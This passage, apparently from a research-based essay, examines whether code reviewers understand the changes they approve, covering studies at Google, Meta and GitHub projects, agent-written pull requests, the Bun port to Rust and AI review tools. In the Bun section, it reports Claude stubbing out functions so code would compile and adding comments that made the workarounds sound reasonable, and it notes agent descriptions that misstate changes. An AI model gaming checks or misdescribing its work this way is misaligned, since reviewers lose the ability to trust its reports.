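Gön and colleagues also found that comment-free pull requests tended to have more late commits, which are edits the author adds after approval. The reviewer may not have seen these edits, which is another reason to doubt that anyone else understood everything the team merged. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often developers reopened the issues associated with the changes. This is mildly reassuring, but reopened issues are an incomplete measure of harm. If the change to the date function broke the sign-up form,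 customers' complaints would probably lead to a new issue about the form, while the original issue about invoices stayed closed.

Sorting reviews by whether they have comments can also put the more careful reviewer in the worse group. One reviewer of the date function might check all 30 callers, find that the author has dealt with each one, and approve without commenting. Another might suggest clearer wording for the error message without looking at any callers.

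The result also depends on what counts as a comment. Graphite, which sells a code review tool, found that 36 percent of merged pull requests in its data had been approved directly with some text. In just over half of these, or 19 percent of all merged pull requests, the review contained fewer than three words, and variations of "LGTM" were among the most common. A study that counts "LGTM" as a comment will classify these reviews as commented, even though they contain no more information than a silent approval.

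A lack of comments is more suspicious when a change is large, because there is more to question. At Google, the average number of comments rose with the size of the change to a peak of 12.5 at about 1,250 lines, then fell. Doğan and Tüzün found a similar pattern in five of their eight projects, where reviews with more than three rounds became more common as changes grew, but less common once a change exceeded 1,000 lines. They suggest that problems may be harder to find in very large changes. Sadowski and colleagues instead attribute the drop at Google to the largest changes often containing generated code or large deletions, which need fewer comments. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many of the lines a person had written.

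### Viewing time at Meta

Time spent looking at a change is a more direct sign of attention than a comment. Meta used Eyeball Time as its safeguard, expecting that more "rubber-stamping", or careless approval, would lower the total.

Viewing time works best as a measure in an experiment that randomly gives a new feature to some reviewers and not to others. Suppose reviewers normally look at a change for five minutes, and the feature leads a tenth of them to approve after ten seconds instead. The average would fall by almost 10 percent, which a company of Meta's size could easily detect. Random assignment should give the two groups similar changes, so easier code in one group is unlikely to explain a difference in viewing time.

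Meta's 2022 account reports several successes in speeding up review. One feature offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish the current one, which increased daily review actions, such as comments and approvals, by 17 percent. Another reminds people about overdue reviews, which cut the share of changes waiting more than three days by 12 percent. The account doesn't give the corresponding figures for Eyeball Time, so readers can't check how well the safeguard held.

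Even with those figures, Eyeball Time could show only whether careless approval had become more common, not how common it already was. If a tenth of approvals were careless before the experiment, they would be part of the average in both groups. A low viewing time for a single change doesn't prove carelessness either, because the reviewer may have discussed the solution with the author the day before, or may know the file so well that a minute is enough.

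### Why reviewers approve what they don't understand

Doğan and Tüzün list three possible causes of LGTM reviews: the reviewer may not know the code, may be too busy, or may not pay attention. In the first two cases, a company rule may require the reviewer to respond anyway. The list is based on published sources and developers' opinions, so it reflects what people believe happens and doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

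Pressure for speed is well documented. In *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity*, Kudrjavets surveyed 75 developers, and those who worked in industry considered it obvious that slowing code delivery was bad for anyone's career. The amount of code to review can add to the pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta contained about twice as many significant lines as a year earlier. If the 51 percent rise in changes per developer applies to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines for others to review.

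It is less clear that reviewers respond to pressure by understanding less. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, which suggests that reviewers at least partly responded by letting changes wait. They would have been more likely to keep up if they had been approving everything at a glance. Kudrjavets found no relationship between the size of a pull request and the time it took to merge in 100 GitHub projects, and none between size and time to acceptance in projects that used two other review tools. This could be because reviewers skimmed large changes, or because most of the time passed before anyone started reading.

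A direct test would measure the quality of reviews with and without pressure. *Nudge* (2020), a study of a Microsoft system that reminds people about overdue pull requests, could have run this test but measured only how long reviews took. The researchers assumed that reminders would lead reviewers to do the same work sooner. They acknowledged that reviewers might feel pressured and rush, or might do better work because they switched tasks less often, and left the question to future research.

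Trust in the author may also explain why developers in their first year at Google typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask fewer questions as they become familiar with the codebase. But the comparison is based on the author's time at Google, not the reviewer's, so the difference may also arise because experienced authors write clearer code or because reviewers examine their code less closely. To separate these possibilities, a company could hide the author's name from a randomly chosen half of reviewers. If experienced authors received more comments from those reviewers than from the others, trust would be part of the explanation.

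Habitually choosing the same reviewer could strengthen this kind of trust. Doğan and Tüzün attribute the habit to convenience and warn that it can make reviews less effective. There can also be a good reason for it. For example, the regular reviewer may be the only other person who knows that part of the system, and so may be the most likely to understand the change.

There is less evidence that reviewers rely on tests instead of reading the code. They have the opportunity to do so, since in 2018 Google's review tool could show test results and the output of 110 automated analysers alongside human comments. Kudrjavets argues that automation now finds many defects that once took a person to find, so a human reviewer has less to add than a decade ago. Neither source measured whether reviewers read less carefully when the checks pass. The best evidence so far is one team lead's remark to Gonçalves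 and colleagues that he trusts the tests when a change is very large.

Lack of expertise is easier to connect to poor understanding, because a much smaller share of first-time reviewers' comments was useful in the Microsoft data. Google tries to prevent the problem by suggesting reviewers who have recently edited or reviewed the files in a change. This may be one reason quick reviews are workable there, so equally quick reviews elsewhere may involve less understanding.

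Some reviewers also don't want to hold up a colleague. Qt's guidelines tell reviewers not to approve a change just for the convenience of a colleague "across the room/corridor", which suggests that someone had seen it happen. A Microsoft developer blog, quoted by Doğan and Tüzün, warns authors that an approval won't help anyone if they got it by complaining that the review was blocking them. These warnings show that projects recognise the problem, but not how common it is. One of Doğan and Tüzün's respondents described an employer that expects reviewers to approve a change only if they would feel comfortable taking ownership of it, and that considers this in promotion decisions.

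### Asking reviewers about what they approved

Researchers don't appear to have published any study in which they questioned people about changes they had just approved at work and checked whether the answers were correct. Some studies have come close. Google's survey was about a specific recent change, but it went to the change's author rather than its reviewers. Gonçalves and colleagues questioned reviewers after watching them work, but saw only five approvals and didn't test the reviewers' understanding. Tao and Kim tested understanding, but with students who weren't approving changes.

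To measure how often reviewers approve changes they don't fully understand, a company could start with a random sample of approvals from its review log, both with and without comments. Reviewers would agree in advance to take part over several months but wouldn't know which of their approvals the researchers would choose, because they would probably read more carefully than usual if they expected questions about every change. The researchers would contact each reviewer within an hour or so of the approval, before the details faded, and would promise not to share individual results with managers.

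For the date function, a reviewer might have to answer three questions:

1. What problem was the author trying to solve?
2. What does the function now do with text it can't convert into a date?
3. What happens when a customer leaves the date of birth blank on the sign-up form?

The author can answer the first question. The researchers should answer the other two by running the program, because the author may also have misunderstood the effects. Someone who had read only the diff could answer the second question but not the third, so the results would show how far reviewers' understanding usually goes.

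Reviewers should first answer without looking at the change, since otherwise they could work out the answers on the spot. But a reviewer may have understood a detail and then forgotten it, so the researchers could show the diff afterwards and ask whether the reviewer had considered the detail before approving, though this answer would depend on the reviewer's honesty. They should also ask what the reviewer had meant to check. If a reviewer took responsibility only for the invoicing code, knowing nothing about the sign-up form should not count as a failure, as long as another reviewer had checked it.

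Some correct answers would be guesses or come straight from the description. To estimate how many, the researchers could give the same questions to developers who had seen only the title and description. If 60 percent of these developers answered the second question correctly, compared with 65 percent of the approvers, reading the code would have added very little.

With 400 approvals from different reviewers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, the interviews would take about 67 hours of reviewers' time, not counting the time to prepare questions for each change. A larger problem would be reviewers who didn't respond. Google's survey had a response rate of 45 percent, which is high for this kind of research. At that rate, if a fifth of the participants couldn't explain their change, the true share among all the approvers could be anywhere from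 9 percent, if everyone who declined understood theirs, to 64 percent, if none of them did. Setting aside working hours for the interviews would probably help more than enlarging the sample.

The researchers could then compare the answers with the log to see whether reviewers who stayed silent or spent little time looking at a change understood it less. If viewing time predicted the answers well for changes of a similar size, the company could use it to estimate how many other approvals came from reviewers who understood the change poorly. If it didn't, a longer Eyeball Time would not show that reviewers understood what they approved.

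## What changes when an AI system writes the code

A reviewer has the same questions about a change whether a person or a coding agent wrote it, but they can be harder to answer when an agent did. There is more code to review, the person who submits it may not understand it, and the description may not match what the code does.

Suppose the developer of the date function asks an agent to stop invoices from going out without a due date. The agent edits the function, writes tests and opens a pull request with the description "All callers updated". If the developer hasn't read the code, she doesn't know whether the sign-up form still accepts a blank date of birth, or even whether the description is true. A person who writes a change usually understands it, even if a colleague approves it carelessly, but if the developer approves the agent's change without reading it, possibly nobody understands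 it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

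In early 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 that had risen to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI, a factor of 1.46 in their main estimate, but reviewers had to handle all of it. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. At 400 lines an hour, reading everything the average developer changed in a month would have taken 13 hours before the target and 31 hours in April 2026.

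The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, partly because it had more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The table combines these totals with the published shares to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
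|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved most of the extra ones without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased about ninefold. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

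The silent approvals don't prove that reviewers understood less, though they are more suspicious here because the pull requests were getting larger. The growth in pull requests without human review is clearer evidence, because only the person who submitted the code could have understood it. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically. If it chose simple ones, less understanding was lost than it appears from the numbers.

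Review also took longer. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9 percent more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have found the code harder to understand, or they may only have been busier and taken longer to get back to it.

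Across the company, average delays grew during 2025 and then shrank because more pull requests went through without a written human comment. Reviewers had not caught up. Among the pull requests that did receive a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the increase.

### What a flat revert rate can show

He et al. found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. An increase could have meant that reviewers were letting more faults through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. The researchers treat this as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent.

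The revert figures are good evidence that quality did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that review was adequate. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Developers may have become more inclined to repair faults as AI made code easier to write. After adjusting for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

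One study checked whether developers had to clean up after AI-authored changes. Within a week of merging one, they were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. However, the comparison covers only the same developer's work over one or two weeks, so it misses faults that surfaced later or that a colleague repaired.

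Slow discovery can also hide an increase in faults when a company is producing more code every month. The number of pull requests tripled in about a year, growing by roughly 10 percent a month. Suppose developers used to revert 2 percent of changes, on average two months after merging them. If faults became a fifth more common, developers would eventually revert 2.4 percent. But this month's reverts would mostly undo changes merged when there were fewer pull requests, so they would still equal only 2 percent of this month's pull requests. If developers usually find serious faults within a day, this distortion almost disappears.

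The data also end in April 2026, when much of the AI-authored code was less than six months old, because AI-authored pull requests spread fastest after November 2025. Reverts, on the other hand, can overstate defects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves them out of its main analysis because developers also undo changes when they redesign or reorganise code that has no defect.

A better test would follow the changes for a year or more and trace each serious fault back to the change that introduced it. The company could then compare human-reviewed changes with similar changes that had no human review. If the two groups had equally few faults, skipping human review would have done little harm to quality, though fewer people would know the code.

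### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimate that using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raises commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent.

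They name review as one of the human bottlenecks behind this gap. Their results for interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, roughly indicate how much of the gap review could explain.

| Output per developer | Increase after adopting an interactive agent |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 741 percent |
| Files changed | 187 percent |
| Commits | 109 percent |
| Pull requests created | 65 percent |
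| Releases | 20 percent |

Most of the decline from lines to releases comes before developers create a pull request, and so before review. Some of it may reflect wordier code. Between commits and releases, only about half of the decline comes after the pull request exists. Review could cause that half, and perhaps some of the rest if developers hold back changes because they expect a long wait. But testing, planning and release decisions also come after that point, and Demirer and colleagues did not count reviewed or merged pull requests.

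The number of releases is also a poor measure of how much software a team delivers. A team that releases monthly will still have 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as many improvements.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from AI is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula for one stage is:

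output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, so total output does too. Doubling the AI input raises the total to 1.21, and further increases can't raise it above 1.26 unless people also do more. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a modest human contribution can limit the whole process. The model works the same way whether the scarce effort goes into review, design or deciding what customers want.

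The same researchers found another gap that code review can't have caused. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching increase in downloads or user reviews.

The company that He and colleagues studied more than doubled its merged pull requests per engineer, partly by merging more of them without human review. This shows that review need not limit how many changes are merged. When reviewers can't keep up, a company can accept longer waits or less review, and less review looks better on measures of output.

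### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Many agent-written pull requests in public projects have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from AI agents, and 16 percent had some human participation. People probably looked at more than 16 percent, because the researchers counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved them.

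These figures reflect the projects as much as the agents. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agent-written ones and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones.

About 26 percent of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. A reviewer can tell an agent to fix a failing test without understanding the test or the code. Not counting these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include remarks such as "lgtm" and "thanks".

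*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than human-written ones, and suggests that reviewers engage with them more actively. But in the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, AI agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on agent-written pull requests, so the higher comment counts may only mean that more automated reviewers were involved.

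In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agent-written pull requests also had a shorter median time to merge than human-written ones in every month examined. People reviewed them less often, although the difference narrowed over time. Merge times varied by tool, with pull requests from GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude taking longer in the comparison of five agents.

Some merges are too fast for anyone to have read much after the pull request appeared. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7 percent of merged agent-written pull requests in one collection were merged within six minutes of being opened. At 400 lines an hour, a person can read 40 lines in that time. Among the merged pull requests that had a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. A six-minute merge may still be careful, because a developer may have spent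 an hour reading the code while the agent was writing it. An automated rule may also have merged the change without anyone reading it, and the records don't distinguish between these cases.

These pull requests merge fast, but developers don't accept them more often. Farrag describes one study in which developers accepted agent-written pull requests less often than human-written ones from the same popular projects. In another, pull requests made with Claude Code merged less often than human-written ones by the same people in the same projects. Most rejections in a hand-checked sample came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, or failing builds and tests, none of which requires the reviewer to have understood the code.

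*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for human-written pull requests but a lower chance for agent-written ones. Discussion may help improve code that a person wrote. When an agent wrote the code, reviewers may start a discussion mainly when something is wrong, then give up if the next attempt is no better. The finding is only a correlation, so it can't confirm either explanation.

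There is little evidence on later defects. He et al. cite research in which developers rewrote agent-written code more often than other code, but people also rewrite code when requirements change. They also cite an experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and had no more trouble maintaining it than code written without AI. Neither result shows how many faults reviewers missed.

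### When the submitter can't explain the change

In a survey by Ebert et al., the most common way of coping with confusion was to ask for more information. Asking helps less if the person who submitted the change never learned how it works. Research cited by He et al. suggests that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of ownership.

At the company studied, managers' output rose by 86 percent when they adopted AI tools, compared with 27 to 42 percent for engineers at different levels. The researchers suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. Some of these managers may know the customers' needs very well but have little recent experience with the code, so they could explain the reason for a change better than its effects.

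A reviewer can ask the agent instead, and may get an answer within seconds rather than waiting hours for a colleague. This could help a great deal with questions about what the code does, because the reviewer can check the answer against the code. But an agent that has only the code can only make a plausible guess about why a change was made. The reason for the date fix, for example, was a complaint about invoices. Attaching the original request to the pull request would give the reviewer a better source.

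An agent's description can also be wrong about the change itself. Duma and colleagues cite a study by Gong and others, which found that developers were less likely to accept agent-written pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code, and took longer to merge the ones they did accept. This suggests that reviewers often notice the mismatch or at least sense that something is wrong, but it doesn't show how many mismatches they overlook.

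Wrong descriptions may be harder to notice when they are detailed. A reviewer can see that "Bug fix" is no help, but "All callers updated" sounds like the result of a careful check. If the agent missed one of 30 callers, the reviewer has to find all 30 to discover the error, and will miss it too if they trust the description.

### A million lines in eleven days

The most extreme test of these problems so far is the port of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the result on 14 May 2026, 11 days after starting. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest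 in the project's success.

Reading the original code at 400 lines an hour would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks of 40 hours. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours, or 63 weeks. If Sumner had read at that rate for eight hours on each of the 11 days, he would have covered 3.5 percent of the new code. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take more than three hours to read.

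Sumner read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he relied mainly on other checks.

| Check | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks | The new program behaved like the old one in the tested cases | Cases that the tests didn't cover |
| The Rust compiler | Most of the code was free of certain memory errors | Mistakes in logic, and code exempt from the compiler's rules |
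| At least two AI reviewers for each piece of work | Differences from the original code and from written translation rules | Mistakes that the AI reviewers also failed to recognise |
| A trial on three of the 1,448 files | Whether the process worked before he used it on the rest | Problems specific to other files |

The tests were especially valuable because they were written for the old program, in a language that didn't depend on Zig. An agent that writes both the code and its tests might misunderstand the task the same way in both, so the tests would pass even though the code was wrong. Claude could not make that mistake with tests that already existed. Sumner did not delete or skip any of them, and he checked that they were really running.

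Sumner also corrected the process instead of individual lines. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, which would compile without doing their job, and added long comments that made the workarounds sound reasonable. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

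By July, the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The line was a check containing an instruction that Bun needed. Zig always runs an instruction inside this kind of check, but the Rust version leaves the whole check out of the released program. A reviewer who compared the two versions without knowing this difference could easily have approved the line.

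Another fault was easier to see. Claude had set a limit to 64 and written in a comment that the value was temporary, but it stayed in the merged code. Bun could therefore handle only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded that number. The tests evidently included no project large enough to reveal the problem, but a person who read that line might well have asked about it.

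Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, but the count includes only faults that people had found, and Sumner published it less than two months after the merge. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic has used the Rust version in its product Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. This confirms that people were using the new code, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

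### Where tests and uniform code can replace reading

The Bun port is a strong argument that a person doesn't have to read every line before approving a change. Sumner knew the reason for the whole port, and the old program showed the correct behaviour in almost every case. The translated code also followed the original closely, so he expected anyone who understood the Zig version to understand the Rust one. Reading all of it would have taken more than a year and might still have missed the faults caused by subtle differences between the languages.

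When code is uniform, a reviewer can reasonably read only a sample. If she checks 60 randomly chosen files out of 1,448 and finds no breach of the translation rules, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the files, or around 70, contain one. A sample of 300, if also clean, would lower the limit to about 1 percent, or 14 files. Sampling can therefore show whether the process works, but it is likely to miss a single serious mistake. Uniformity also means that a wrong rule in the translation guide would affect every file that uses it.

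A stricter programming language can make some of a reviewer's checks unnecessary. In Bun's Zig version, reviewers had to check where the program released each piece of memory and whether it might release it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors, except in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe". In July, such sections made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. At 400 lines an hour, reading them would take 68 hours, compared with 1,950 hours for all the Rust code. A reviewer would also need to read some of the surrounding code, but one person could do it.

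Few changes have all these advantages. The date fix is meant to change what the program does, so the old version can't be the standard for judging the new one. If the agent doesn't know that customers leave the date of birth blank, it will probably omit that case from both the code and the tests. Someone has to know about the sign-up form, whether they learn about it from the code or from the people who run the form.

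### Rules that keep a person responsible

Some open source projects have responded by making the person who submits code responsible for understanding it. LLVM, which makes tools for building software, allows contributors to use AI but requires them to read everything it generates before asking for a review and to be able to answer questions about it. Linux kernel developers don't allow an AI agent to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The person submitting the code must review the AI's work, add the line and take responsibility.

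Requiring people to answer questions about code is easier to enforce than requiring them to read it, because a reviewer can ask, for example, what happens when the date of birth is blank and judge the reply. Like an approval, a signature can come from someone who has read nothing, but it may still make people more careful by making clear who will get the blame.

Such rules can also take a lot of time to follow. If the developers in the study by He and colleagues had read every line they submitted in April 2026, at 400 lines an hour, they would have spent about two hours of each active day reading. That may be worthwhile, particularly if it spares reviewers from working out code that its own submitter can't explain, but it would use up some of the time that AI saved.

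The company moved in the other direction when it introduced automatic approvals. He and colleagues don't object to this in principle, but advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, set targets for the depth of review, and track the code that people no longer read. Reviewers could then spend their time on changes like the date fix instead of routine ones.

There is little evidence of how well any of these rules work. People have been reviewing a growing share of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, but new rules are only one possible reason. How much a person must understand before code goes into use is an open question, according to He and colleagues. A project could learn more by asking a random sample of contributors to explain their changes before and after it introduced a rule. It could then check whether the changes they explained well had fewer faults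 a year later.

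## Whether AI review tools add to human understanding or replace it

AI review tools can help a reviewer understand a change by summarising it or answering questions about it. They can also search the change for defects, and finding these can improve the code even if the reviewer learns almost nothing about it. Most of the evidence on AI-assisted review concerns defects.

### Summaries, answers and findings

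| Kind of help | What goes in | What the reviewer sees | What it could help the reviewer understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The diff, and sometimes the original request or related code | A short account of the change | What the change does, and why if the input includes the request |
| Answer | A question, the diff, and code the tool looks up | A reply, ideally pointing to the relevant lines | Anything the reviewer thinks to ask about |
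| Finding | The diff, and sometimes the whole codebase | Comments on particular lines | Correctness and risk at those lines |

The input limits what any of these tools can contribute. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a fast, cheap tool that gives the model only the functions containing the changed lines. For the date fix, such a tool would receive the date function but none of its 30 callers, so it couldn't detect what happens on the sign-up form. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's review tool, Trębacz (2025) reports that reviews based on the whole repository are significantly better than those based on the diff alone.

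Answers also depend on the reviewer's questions, and a reviewer who has never heard of the sign-up form won't ask about it. This may be one reason developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that showed a complete AI review at the start to one that waited for questions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), which tested both, found that the preference depended on how well the reviewer knew the code and how serious the change was. The comparison shows which tool developers liked more, which may not be the one that taught them more.

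*Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) proposes that the AI review tool should ask questions too. For example, if a change adds a time limit, the tool could ask the author whether the limit also applies to repeated attempts, then check the answer against the code and request a test if there is none. The paper warns that badly timed or long-winded questions could add to the work of review.

### Reviewers who start from an AI-written review

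Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI-written review affects the person who reads it. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers, 28 of them professionals, review the programs. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional faults.

The developers wrote 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and 24 starting from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had prepared this last set of starting reviews themselves but told the developers that it was generated automatically.

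| Result | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | Median of 50 percent | Median of 50 percent | Usually all |
| Total issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time spent (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that drew comments, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

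ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. If they had kept those issues and found half of the others, they would have reached about 71 percent. They may have found so few partly because ChatGPT missed the hardest ones. But they also commented mostly on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, whereas developers who worked from scratch commented on more varied parts of the code. The additional issues reported by those who started from ChatGPT's reviews were mainly minor.

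Researchers who study automation call this an error of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people have made both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation, and the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In the date example, a tool might leave three comments on the invoicing code and none on the sign-up form. The reviewer would then have three reasons to look at the invoicing code and might assume the form is fine because the tool didn't comment on it.

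A few comments may do less harm than a full review. In the earlier experiment, seeing one existing comment about a bug didn't distract reviewers from other kinds of bugs. ChatGPT's reviews listed almost nine issues on average, so they may have looked complete.

The differences in time and confidence in Tufano and colleagues' experiment could be due to chance, so they don't show that AI reviews slow people down, but there is also no sign of the expected time savings. Reviewers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers' confidence hardly changed because a list of issues doesn't help anyone understand the program.

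*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024 that found a similar drawback. An AI tool wrote fixes for reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these fixes, and engineers said they felt obliged to check them before approving. Meta then showed the fixes to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, and the delay disappeared. The extra time is a good sign in one respect, since reviewers were evidently reading the AI's code before approving it.

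Tufano and colleagues studied small programs and a model that is now old. A better model would miss fewer issues, but reviewers would still have to read and check its comments unless they accepted them on trust.

### From CriticGPT to reviews of every change

Around the same time, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. It was meant for the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers during training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, then compared how many CriticGPT and other contractors found. CriticGPT caught many more, even though the contractors reviewing the code had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

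Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They mainly removed trivial complaints and reports of bugs that didn't exist. To do that, they had to understand the lines CriticGPT had commented on, but not necessarily the rest of the program. The examples were short, with no other files to consult, so the experiment is weak evidence about changes like the date fix.

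OpenAI has since moved from reviewing isolated answers to reviewing its own codebase. According to Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, an AI reviewer now checks all of the company's internal pull requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present it as a way to monitor code-writing systems that people can't assume are trustworthy. The reviewer and the system that writes the code are part of the same model, so they may share some blind spots. Trębacz also sees a new risk that developers will rely too much on the reviewer.

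Anthropic uses an AI review tool on nearly all of its pull requests, but leaves approval to people. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that review had become a bottleneck and that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examines an earlier deployment at the appliance maker Beko. Google's AutoCommenter checks code against the company's written best practices.

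| Deployment | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers' reactions to the AI reviewer | Over 80 percent positive |
| OpenAI | AI comments that led the author to change the code | 52.7 percent |
| Anthropic | Pull requests with substantive review comments | 16 percent before, 54 percent after |
| Beko | AI comments that developers marked as resolved | 73.8 percent |
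| Google | AI comments that developers resolved | About 40 percent |

OpenAI's 52.7 percent figure comes second-hand from ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex*, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites the Google estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic sell these tools, so they have an interest in good results.

These figures suggest that developers find many of the comments worth acting on, but they don't show that the code improved as much. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion or applying a suggested edit doesn't establish that the author fixed the problem. The figures are even weaker evidence about understanding, because Anthropic's tool could have more than tripled the share of pull requests with substantive comments while the company's engineers read the same amount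 of code as before.

### Explanations that raise confidence

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides the best evidence that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true, in this case about a function's result. The researchers showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-generated assertions and asked whether each assertion described the function correctly. Most assertions came with a plain-English explanation, and the researchers varied how well it matched the assertion.

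The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident about both. One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, listing each number once. According to an incorrect assertion for this function, a number that appeared twice in the first list should also appear twice in the result. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the mistake.

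Even accurate explanations brought no significant improvement. The most harmful explanations were true but incomplete, leaving out one of the conditions in the assertion.

| Explanation | Correct judgments | Average confidence (0 to 5) |
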